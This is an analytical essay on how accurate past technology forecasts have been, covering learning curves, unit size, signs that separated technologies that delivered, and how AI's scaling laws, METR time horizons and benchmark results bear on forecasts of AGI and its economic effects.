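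Kahn and Wiener's misses were mostly innovations that hadn't happened by 2000, but a list like theirs can hardly reveal that a technology came sooner than expected. An innovation that arrived in 1975 counted as a success, and one they had never thought of didn't count at all. A low hit rate therefore shows that many of the innovations people name don't arrive in time, but it can't show that people overestimate the pace of technology in general.

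About 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communications were right, against less than half in every other field. The economist John Kay reviewed the same book in Kay (1998), *The future is not what it used to be*, and similarly concluded that anyone who had extended the pace of progress from 1966 would have expected far too much in transport, materials and medicines, and too little only in electronics. Albright advises forecasters to look for sustained trends in the underlying technology, where falling costs let more people experiment. AI runs on electronics and has benefited from such a trend, but its own forecasters in those decades did badly, so being in the right field wasn't enough to make their forecasts accurate.

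*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) examined predictions by Americans and also found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Experts did little better than non-experts. Predictions that things would stay as they were did no better than predictions of change, so doubting every new technology would not have made a forecaster more accurate. Predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, which should worry both sides of the 2023 debate, since they disagreed mainly about AI's effects.

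In a 2013 study of dated forecasts from many sources, Shannon Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the wait for an event as to underestimate it. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative methods or covered shorter horizons. A forecast of something that never happens can't be compared with an actual date, so the finding about wait times doesn't show whether forecast technologies will arrive.

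### Should forecasters discount every date?

These studies suggest that when someone predicts an invention by a given year, the chance that it will exist by then is probably below half, unless there is a strong trend behind it. They don't support moving every date back, because forecasters with no particular stake in a technology seem to err in both directions, and the direction depends heavily on the field.

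Levermore tried such a correction on the 2016 survey. He measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower scores are better.

| Change to every waiting time | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times as long | 0.27 |
| 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| None | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
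| 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |

Either correction would have made the researchers less accurate. The test is rough, because Levermore rounded the probabilities and had only 32 tasks. The researchers' score also isn't impressive, since someone who gave every task the same 28 percent chance would have scored about 0.22. The researchers judged the overall pace well, but their forecasts did little to identify which tasks would come first.

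The more consistent fault in expert forecasts is overconfidence. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, report that the true values too often fall outside the ranges that experts give. Correcting for this means widening the range around the same central date, which raises the forecast probability of both a very early and a very late arrival of AGI.

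## Signs that separate technologies that delivered

Widening the range applies the same adjustment to every technology. To say more about AI in particular, a forecaster needs signs that were visible in advance and more common among technologies that delivered than among those that disappointed.

Expert enthusiasm is a poor sign that a technology will deliver. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, checked 40 "breakthrough" technologies that the editors of MIT's *Technology Review* had picked between 2001 and 2005 after consulting leading specialists. By about 2015, only four had annual sales above $10 billion. Fourteen had less than $100 million, including nanowires and nano solar cells, and seven were too vague to grade. The editors had also missed smartphones, cloud computing and six other new products whose sales passed $10 billion.

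Funk thinks the editors paid too much attention to university research, and that successful products mostly appeared when some component, such as memory chips or internet connections, became good and cheap enough to make them possible. This is plausible, but he found the products the editors missed by looking for successes in the business press, so he didn't count failures that relied on the same components. He also listed driverless vehicles and virtual reality among the technologies that benefit from such components, and both have been slow to spread. His results depend partly on when he graded the picks. Natural language processing, one of the 2001 picks, had sales of only $1 billion to $5 billion at the time, and the field later produced ChatGPT.

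### Six candidate signs

These signs all have a good reason behind them:

- measured progress on the thing customers want;
- paying users who don't profit from the technology's reputation;
- falling cost per unit;
- short cycles of building and testing;
- no single threshold below which the product is worthless;
- results that independent groups have reproduced.

Solar buyers wanted cheap power, and the price per watt measured almost exactly that. Fusion's triple product is only a proxy for what buyers want, and it rose enormously while fusion put no electricity on the grid. Lift measurements from a wind tunnel are also a proxy, but the Wright brothers flew two years after making theirs. Progress on a proxy is a better sign when engineers know what else the product needs and can afford to build it.

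A customer who spends their own money on a product and buys it again has tested it more thoroughly than most reviewers do. Someone who buys a cryptocurrency hoping that its price will rise provides weaker evidence, because they gain if other people believe the claims made for it. Yet the boom in expert systems ended even though one of them, R1, was saving its satisfied owner millions of dollars a year. Solar power did deliver, but a forecaster who insisted on unsubsidised customers would have dismissed it. In Roberts's podcast *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, the researcher Tobias Schmidt recalls that solar was long the most expensive way to produce electricity, and that subsidies in countries such as Germany and Spain took it beyond its niche.

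Solar power had the advantage of being useful long before it was cheap. A weak panel can run a calculator, and calculator sales help to pay for better panels. A fusion plant has no electricity to sell until it produces more than it uses. When a technology has to cross a threshold like this, developers can't fund progress from sales and outsiders can't easily see it. The wait isn't always long, though. Aeroplanes were useless until they could fly, and nuclear reactors until they could sustain a chain reaction, but both arrived sooner than leading experts had predicted.

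Independent replication protects against mistakes and staged demonstrations. In 1989 two chemists in Utah announced that they had produced fusion in a jar at room temperature. Most laboratories that tried to repeat the experiment failed, and interest soon collapsed. Twenty years earlier, British physicists had taken their own equipment to Moscow and confirmed the temperatures that Soviet researchers claimed for their tokamak, but tokamaks still don't supply any electricity. Replication is therefore useful for exposing false claims but is little help in predicting whether a real effect will become a product.

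### Wright's law

Falling cost is the sign with the most data behind it. Under Wright's law, which forecast solar costs well, the cost of a product falls by a fixed share each time the total number ever made doubles. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimated this share for 51 technologies. Their figures imply about 44 percent for transistors, 23 percent for solar modules and 5 percent for wind turbines.

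Suppose a solar module costs $100 when manufacturers have made a million of them. If the cost falls 23 percent each time the total doubles, it is $77 after two million, $59 after four million and $46 after eight million. After ten doublings, or roughly a billion modules, it is about $7. Each doubling takes twice as many modules as the last, so the cost falls quickly only while production is growing quickly. In Lafond and colleagues' data, the total number of solar modules grew by about 37 percent a year. That means a doubling every 2.2 years and an 11 percent fall in cost each year. If the total had grown by only 7 percent a year, each doubling would have taken ten years and the cost would have fallen by about 2.5 percent a year.

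In Nagy and colleagues' hindcasting test (forecasts from past dates, checked against later data), Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, but a version of Moore's law in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, regardless of production, did almost as well. The two are nearly impossible to tell apart when production grows exponentially, as it did for most of the 62 technologies. So the test supports extrapolating a falling cost, but it doesn't show that making more of something lowers its cost.

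The test also shows how uncertain such forecasts are. From 33 years of solar data ending in 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020. They expected an error of about a factor of two in either direction, which gives a range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030, their range was 0.4 to 11 cents.

Lafond and colleagues warn that their data come from cost curves already published by other researchers, so the sample isn't representative. People are more likely to publish a curve for a product that got cheaper. Falling prices can also cause production to grow, because customers buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Other studies have found large improvements in technologies with very little production.

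Wright's law can't be applied to fusion power or molecular assemblers, because nobody has produced a first unit of either. A technology can also succeed without a steep fall in cost. Wind turbines became a major source of electricity even though their cost fell by only 5 percent per doubling of cumulative production in this data.

### Small units and large plants

Unit size seems to partly explain why some technologies' costs fall much faster than others'. In *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020) compared energy technologies ranging from small household devices to power stations. Technologies with smaller units had larger cost reductions each time cumulative production doubled, and those with cheaper units took less time to grow from 1 to 50 percent of their market. In data on 350 electricity projects, cost overruns tended to be worse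 for larger nuclear, hydroelectric and thermal plants, but not for larger solar and wind farms, which consist of many copies of the same unit.

*Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (Malhotra and Schmidt, 2020) explains the differences by design complexity and the need for customisation. Solar panels are much the same in India and Switzerland, so a factory anywhere can use an improvement made elsewhere, while biomass plants have to suit the local fuel. In Roberts's interview, Schmidt suggests judging complexity by whether changing one part means changing many others. A phone will usually accept a bigger battery of the same voltage, but longer blades can tear a wind turbine apart.

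These features determine how often engineers can learn from their mistakes. A nuclear plant can take ten years from the first study to operation, so, as *Which Technologies Have Learning Curves?* points out, a new idea takes ten years to test. A solar manufacturer can change one of hundreds of production steps and see the result much sooner. The number of steps also matters, because a product that is too simple to make, such as Schmidt's example of a stone axe, leaves little to improve.

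The relationship is loose. In Wilson and colleagues' data, unit size accounts for about a third of the variation in cost reductions, and unit cost accounts for about a fifth of the variation in how fast technologies spread. Cars spread slowly despite being fairly small, because they needed new roads and new ways of living. Nuclear power spread with government support while its costs were rising. Building bigger can also save money. Larger plants explain almost three quarters of the fall in the cost of American coal power between 1908 and 1970.

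The IPCC's *Demand technologies show high learning rates*, a chart of 41 technologies, has the same general pattern. It draws on work by Bart Sweerts and colleagues, and the University of Amsterdam's *Think small learn fast might be the way to go* (2020) reports their cautions. Many published learning rates are based only on overall cost, which hides why the cost fell, and a young technology has more room to improve than a mature one. Most of this evidence is about energy, so it only weakly supports claims about software.

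AI has features of both groups. Each chatbot answer is a small, cheap unit, and a developer can release an improved model to millions of users at once. But training a leading model takes an enormous computing centre and a great deal of money, so it is more like building a power station. This research supports optimistic forecasts if AGI mostly needs better software on existing computers, but fusion is a closer comparison if AGI needs a series of ever larger training runs.

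Fast cycles don't guarantee a useful product either. Programmers could launch a new blockchain within weeks and launched thousands, but shipping companies still had little reason to share their records on one.

### The technologies compared

The table scores the best-known cases on the six signs, each as of a date before its outcome was clear. "Nanotechnology" here means Drexler's assemblers, because nanoscale materials are too varied for a single score. The entries are judgments, and informed people disagree on those marked "contested".

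| Technology and date | Progress on what customers want | Disinterested paying users | Falling unit cost | Short cycles | No threshold | Independent replication | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power, 2000 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Delivered |
| Internet, 1993 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Delivered |
| Fusion power, 1976 | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Experiments only |
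| Nanotechnology, 1992 | No | No | No | No | No | No | Never built |
| Blockchain for business records, 2015 | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Mostly abandoned |
| Driverless taxis, 2016 | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Late, in some cities |
| AI, October 2022 | Contested | Partly | Contested | Yes | Contested | Yes | Open |
| AI, late 2026 | Contested | Yes | Contested | Yes | Contested | Yes | Open |

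The internet has a "partly" entry because in 1993 universities and governments still paid for much of it. Driverless cars have "partly" entries because engineers could change the software in a day but needed hundreds of millions of miles of driving to show that a change was safe. The cars' sensors were also getting cheaper, though no one was yet selling the finished service.

Most of the contested entries for AI depend on what the promise is. As a writing or programming aid, AI has no threshold to reach, since even a mediocre assistant is useful. AGI may have one, if the last few abilities are the hardest and an employer can't replace the human until the system has them all. A given level of ability keeps getting cheaper, even as the largest training runs get more expensive. Benchmark scores were mainly a proxy in 2022, and by 2026 people were arguing about how much the systems' work is worth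 to customers. The clearest change between 2022 and 2026 is in the number of paying users.

These rows show that AI had more of the signs in 2022 than fusion, assemblers or corporate blockchain had at the dates listed for them, so it was already questionable to put AI in the same class. But the signs AI most clearly has are evidence that AI products will improve and sell, which many people who doubt near-term AGI also expect.

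### How far to trust the list

Progress on what customers want, falling cost and the lack of a threshold each get a full "yes" for the two successes, solar power and the internet, and for none of the other four older technologies. With only six cases, a sign could fit perfectly by chance. If a sign has no connection with success and is equally likely to be present or absent in each case, the chance that it is present in both successes and absent in the other four is (1/2)^6, or 1 in 64. Nobody keeps a record of the signs they considered and dropped, but someone who considered 45 such signs would have about an even chance of finding at least one that fits perfectly.

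Hindsight also affects the entries themselves. A sceptic in 2000 could have marked solar power "no" for paying users because governments subsidised so many of them, and could have argued that it would be worthless as a major power source until it was cheaper than coal. Both objections seem weaker now mainly because people know what happened.

Turning the table into a likelihood ratio shows the size of the problem. Costs fell for both technologies that delivered and for none of the other four. With so few cases it is safer to use Laplace's rule, which gives (2 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 75 percent, for technologies that deliver and (0 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 17 percent, for the rest. The ratio is 4.5. The "partly" for driverless taxis depends on a judgment about the price of sensors, and changing it to "yes" would double the second figure to 33 percent and reduce the ratio to 2.25. The earlier mixture of two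 classes gave AI a 10 percent chance of belonging with the technologies that delivered, and AGI a 5.8 percent chance of arriving by some date. A ratio of 4.5 would raise these chances to 33 percent and 14.7 percent, while a ratio of 2.25 would raise them to 20 percent and 9.6 percent. Multiplying the ratios for all six signs would make the problem worse, because a technology with short cycles is also likely to have falling costs.

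A proper test would use technologies that were not used to draw up the list of signs. A researcher could take about 100 that meet a fixed definition today, whether or not they look promising, and have two people independently score each one. The researcher would then publish a probability of delivery for each technology, with a deadline and a definition of success. If half the technologies had most of the signs, and 55 percent of that half delivered compared with 25 percent of the rest, the gap would be more than three times its standard error. With only three technologies in each group, the standard error would be larger than the gap.

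The signs would also have to predict better than simpler rules. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* found that forecasts about computers and communications were far more accurate than the rest, so a forecaster might do just as well by asking only whether a technology is electronic. Another simple rule would be to look at how fast a technology is improving. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) used patents to estimate this rate for technologies in every field, and found that the fastest are mostly software. Their estimates are online, where later researchers can check them. A technology can improve quickly without delivering on its promise, but a list of signs that predicts no better than these rates would add nothing.

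Testing the signs on technologies chosen in 2026 would take ten years or more to produce useful results, which is too slow for anyone forecasting AGI now. Hindcasting, or testing forecasts against past data, is faster. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used it on 53 technologies to check both their cost forecasts and their estimates of how large the errors would be. Someone could test the signs in the same way on old lists such as *Technology Review*'s, scoring each entry from documents of the time. The graders shouldn't know the outcomes, which rules out famous technologies but leaves plenty of obscure ones.

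Adding more signs would probably not help. Nagy and colleagues tried a rule that combined Wright's law with Moore's law. It fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so poor that they left it out of their final comparison.

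## Whether deep learning's record took AI out of the class

AI's benchmark scores are the best reason to separate it from the technologies that disappointed. Most of those scores come from deep learning, which trains large networks of simple connected units on examples instead of programming rules. It became the field's dominant method after 2012. If deep learning had already made AI a different kind of case by October 2022, forecasters in the tournament who reasoned from earlier AI booms were using an outdated reference class. Even if it hadn't, the results of the four years since then might have made AI a different kind of case.

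### What a careful reader could see by October 2022

Deep learning improved image recognition first. In the annual ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories and were marked correct if the right label was among their five guesses. The winner's error rate was about 26 percent in 2011. A deep network cut it to about 15 percent in 2012, and by 2015 the winner's rate was below 4 percent, compared with roughly 5 percent for a person who had practised.

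The next successes were in games. By 2015 DeepMind had a single design that could learn dozens of Atari games from the screen image and the score. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go the following year. In 2017 AlphaZero used one algorithm to learn chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and became stronger than any human at all three. A sceptic could reasonably set these results aside, since games have fixed rules and allow unlimited practice.

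Language models were harder to dismiss. OpenAI trained its GPT models to predict the next word in a large collection of text. GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. GPT-3, released in 2020, had much the same design but 175 billion parameters. It could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic when its prompt included a few examples, although OpenAI hadn't trained it specifically for any of those tasks.

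Researchers also had trouble writing tests that stayed hard for models. GLUE, a set of language tests, came out in 2018, and models passed its human score in about a year. They passed the human score on SuperGLUE, its harder 2019 successor, by January 2021. But a high score could mean little. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a 2025 essay, points out that by 2018 language models were beating people on a reading comprehension test while still being useless for most tasks.

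Participants in the tournament knew much of this record and mostly disagreed about what it meant. In the rationales that Hadshar quotes, team 341 listed major progress over five years in almost every standard branch of AI, including vision, speech and planning, and team 339 saw no clear sign of a slowdown. Team 336 thought that more computing power and data probably couldn't overcome every bottleneck, but it warned that most of its members might "drastically underestimate" the coming advances.

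### The power law between computing power and loss

The strongest evidence that the progress would continue was a regularity that few general readers had heard of. A language model gives each possible next word a probability. Its loss is a measure of how surprised it is by the actual text, so the loss falls as the model gives the right words higher probabilities. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained many models of different sizes and found that the loss L depended on the computing power C used in training:

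L = (C₀/C)^0.05

Here C₀ is a constant fitted to the results. This is a power law, which makes a straight line on a graph where each step along either axis multiplies the value by a fixed factor. Ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a fall of 11 percent, and a million times as much cuts the loss in half.

The law means that progress is expensive but predictable. A company can train a few small models, fit the law to their results and forecast the loss of a model it hasn't built yet. Nobody could have made such a forecast about the next expert system. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, and reported in March 2023 that the forecast had been accurate.

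The law was also only a fit to past results. In March 2022 researchers at DeepMind corrected it, having found that companies were making their models too large for the amount of text they used. Their own model, Chinchilla, outperformed one with four times as many parameters that had taken about the same computing power to train. Their formula was

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of text, and A and B are constants. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A sceptic could note that the law had needed revision within two years. An optimist could note that the revision had made progress cheaper.

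Forecasting a model's loss isn't enough to predict what the model will be able to do. GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers fairly well, while smaller models of the same design mostly couldn't, and the smooth loss curve showed no sign of the change. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, later made this one of their main objections to forecasts based on scaling. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had raised a related doubt in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a March 2022 essay arguing that scaling laws were observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law might.

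By then, deep learning had also fallen short of some predictions. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of its pioneers, said that people should stop training radiologists because within five years, or perhaps ten, neural networks would be better at reading scans. Hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2022.

### Time horizons since 2022

The best-known measure of later progress comes from METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California. It first times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then runs AI systems on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

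chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80 percent horizon, which is always shorter. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported that the 50 percent horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

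The table gives METR's estimates for some leading models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) also lists several of them.

| Model | Released | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
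| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview, the horizon doubled at least eight times in about three years, or once every four and a half months. No one in the 2022 tournament had these measurements, because METR didn't publish its method until March 2025.

The latest entries are very uncertain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using, because a model's limit can't be measured if it completes nearly all of them. Lee reports a confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 of 5 to 66 hours. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent (METR, 2026). The gap between GPT-5 and those older models became two to four times as wide. Correcting a modelling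 mistake then lowered the results for recent models by up to 20 percent, according to a METR analysis from March 2026.

METR has since added much longer tasks and published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

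The same update included tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and said the result didn't surprise him.

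### Other benchmarks since 2022

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. The points have no natural unit, but Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, notes that a gain of about five points has accompanied each doubling of METR's 80 percent horizon. By that rule, the 17-point gain from GPT-5 to Astra would correspond to more than three doublings in thirteen months.

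AI systems nearly solved some benchmarks little more than a year after failing them almost completely. The ARC Prize Foundation designs puzzles that are easy for people but hard for AI systems. When it released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, leading models scored below 5 percent. GPT-5.2 passed 50 percent that December, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77 percent two months later.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games without instructions. People can solve all of them, but the best model at release scored about 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July. In September the foundation scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7 percent with the standard supporting software it uses to compare models, and at 99.9 percent with software that included memory features designed by OpenAI. The foundation said it wasn't claiming that Astra was AGI.

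FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best model solved about 5 percent of them in July 2025. Epoch AI later found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set, with 43 problems in Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra scored about 98 percent on these in September 2026, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores on it no longer distinguished the best models.

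### The case for taking AI out

Progress in deep learning has been cumulative in a way that progress in earlier booms wasn't. The builders of an expert system for computer orders had little to pass on to someone building one for medicine. Developers of language models reuse the same methods, data and chips, and each new model can usually do what the previous one did and more.

The progress has also been general. Unlike the chess computer of 1997, successive GPT models improved at translation, programming and mathematics together. However, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that the original time horizons covered only software and research tasks, and that AI's abilities vary greatly between kinds of task.

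Finally, some of the progress was predictable from its inputs, though this is well established for loss and much less so for abilities. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes extending METR's trend to forecast the longest 50 percent horizon at the end of 2026. On 14 January her median forecast was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. She knew the trend well and had adjusted for a possible acceleration, but by early March she thought the forecast much too low. If the reported horizon of a working week is right, the horizon had reached the upper end of her range by November, although METR had changed its tasks again by then.

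Fusion's progress was also cumulative and fairly predictable, until the next machine cost too much. Deep learning could stall for a similar reason, because under the power law each 11 percent cut in the loss takes ten times the computing power.

AI companies may have found a way around that. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the benchmark index of Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the speedup, and attributes most of it to AI's help with research. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs could explain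 much of it.

Outsiders can't settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) agrees with METR but concedes that someone looking only at publicly released models could argue that the rate of progress hadn't changed, apart from a jump at Claude Mythos.

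### Leaked answers, faulty tests and human timings

A benchmark can overstate progress if models were trained on the answers. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real programming problems, came from public software projects, so its solutions were on the internet. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59 percent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

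Leaked answers raise scores, while faulty tests lower them. Together they make a very high score suspicious, because a program that passes a faulty test may have remembered the expected answer. At least 82 of the 500 problems, about 16 percent, were faulty, so the difference between 80 and 90 percent on this benchmark meant very little. Leaks are a weaker explanation for scores on ARC-AGI-3 and METR's mostly unpublished tasks.

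Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* also objects that the tasks behind these horizons are contrived and that METR timed a very small, biased sample of people. If those people were twice as slow as typical programmers, every horizon in the table would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error grew with the length of the task. This is possible, because Cotra says METR more often had to guess the human times for its longest tasks.

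Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argue in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025) that the time an expert needs is a strange way to rate a task's difficulty. One of METR's tasks, writing code to match payments across currencies and time zones, took experts almost 24 hours. A task like this can take a long time because it has many fiddly rules, even if no single step is hard.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, roughly as METR assumes. The jump from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. This discounts much of the progress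 between GPT-4 and o1, but not later progress.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), Marcus adds that succeeding half the time is a low bar, and that reliability has always been the main problem with these systems. Naam puts the 80 percent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours. If its 50 percent horizon is 16 hours, b in the formula is 1, and METR's curve gives a 95 percent horizon of about 50 minutes and a 99 percent horizon of about 10 minutes. These last two figures extrapolate the curve well beyond what it can support, but they suggest why a system that can finish a two-day task might still need constant checking. If the whole curve keeps moving, requiring higher reliability delays progress but doesn't stop it. Four hours is two doublings behind 16, or less than a year at the recent pace.

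Marcus also argues that many recent gains come from tools such as code interpreters rather than from larger models. He may be right, which would support his view that pure scaling has limits. But this matters little for a forecast of AGI's date, because developers could build AGI by combining a language model with conventional software as well as from a language model alone.

### How the systems do on real work

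Ramez Naam, a technology writer known partly for forecasting the fall in solar costs, compares the horizons with records from inside AI companies. He finds that AI systems succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for unclear instructions and broken tools. Benchmark trends imply horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

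Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled programmers who are new to the task. An expert who knows the code might be up to ten times faster, which would leave a factor of three or four. Naam also disputes that exponential growth will soon close the gap. The full gap, a factor of 33, is only five doublings, but he finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted.

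OpenAI's own summary is more encouraging. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without help:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could manage at this level of success more than doubled in seven months. This growth is slower than METR's latest doubling time implies, but still fast. Naam's figures and OpenAI's are compatible if the systems are getting much better at hard tasks while still failing at many short ones. Success also varies with the kind of work, with rates of 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing some kinds of code.

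### Applying the likelihood ratio

By October 2022, AI had decades of measured progress toward its goal. Of four earlier disappointments (fusion, assemblers, expert systems and corporate blockchain), only fusion had such a record, so Laplace's rule puts its probability among disappointments at (1 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 33 percent. Most technologies that deliver probably have such a record, so 80 percent is a reasonable guess for them. The likelihood ratio is then 80/33, or 2.4, in favor of AI belonging with the technologies that deliver.

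In the earlier mixture of two classes, a ratio of 2.4 raises the example forecast from 5.8 to 10 percent for someone who started 90 percent sure that AI was overhyped, and from 17.2 to about 25 percent for someone who started 60 percent sure. Deep learning's record therefore deserved considerable weight in 2022, but it didn't justify taking AI out of the class altogether.

The record since then is much stronger, but how much it should change a forecast depends on which kind of disappointment the forecaster means. AI's progress could stall, AGI could remain far off while AI improves, or AI could change the economy only slowly.

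### Would progress stall?

Predictions in 2022 that deep learning was about to reach its limits were wrong. Every major measure kept rising for the next four years, and several rose faster than before. Faults in individual benchmarks can't explain results this broad, and even the internal records that critics prefer show improvement.

Suppose a more moderate sceptic gave a stall a 20 percent chance each year. The chance of four years without one would then be 0.8^4, or 41 percent, compared with 81 percent if the yearly risk were 5 percent. The evidence favours the lower risk by only two to one, so four good years don't rule out a stall in the next ten. Fusion's triple product, for example, rose for 26 years before it stopped. But a forecaster who still expects a stall needs to identify a cause, because the fact that earlier AI booms ended is no longer enough.

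### Is AGI near?

Deep learning's record makes near AGI, meaning AGI within about five years, much more plausible than it looked in 2022, but doesn't establish that it is near. Benchmark scores have risen fastest where a computer can check the answer, because developers can then train a system by automatically rewarding correct answers. We would see most of the same scores if AI mastered checkable tasks but remained poor at choosing what to work on. So even these impressive scores give only a modest likelihood ratio for near AGI over distant AGI, perhaps 2 or 3.

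The evidence on open-ended work is thin and mostly unfavourable. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1 percent cost about $2,500 in human work. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run. Only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made meaningful gains, of about 1 and 1.5 percent. Newer models might do much better, since models soon did well on the benchmarks that critics cited in 2025 as proof of AI's weakness. Steady improvement on tasks that need judgment would be better evidence that AGI is near than top scores on another mathematics test.

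No system yet has general acceptance as AGI, but a forecaster who has counted the years without AGI has already allowed for that.

### Will economic change be fast?

Deep learning's record is weak evidence about whether AI still belongs in the class of overhyped technologies. Electricity and computers also improved steadily for decades, but they took decades to change how most firms worked. We would expect benchmark scores much like today's whether or not AI follows the same path, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

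*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes the best-developed case for slow change. It separates progress in AI methods from building useful products, and both from adoption, which depends on how fast people, firms and regulations can adapt. GPT-4 did well on the bar exam, for example, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions. The usual reply is that software spreads without new factories or power lines, and that AI might help firms reorganise around it.

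Anthropic should be close to the best case for fast change, since its staff are experts with early access to the strongest models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR estimated that the company's overall progress was only 1.9 times as fast as before. Self-reports are often too high, and points on an index aren't the same as output, but bottlenecks alone could produce a gap of this size. If AI makes half of a project 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54 percent, of the original time, which is less than a twofold speedup. Most firms have more work that AI can't yet speed up than Anthropic does, including work that involves machinery, customers or legal approval. The sceptics in the 2023 debate who expected powerful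 AI to change the economy slowly therefore still have a good case, which higher benchmark scores won't refute.

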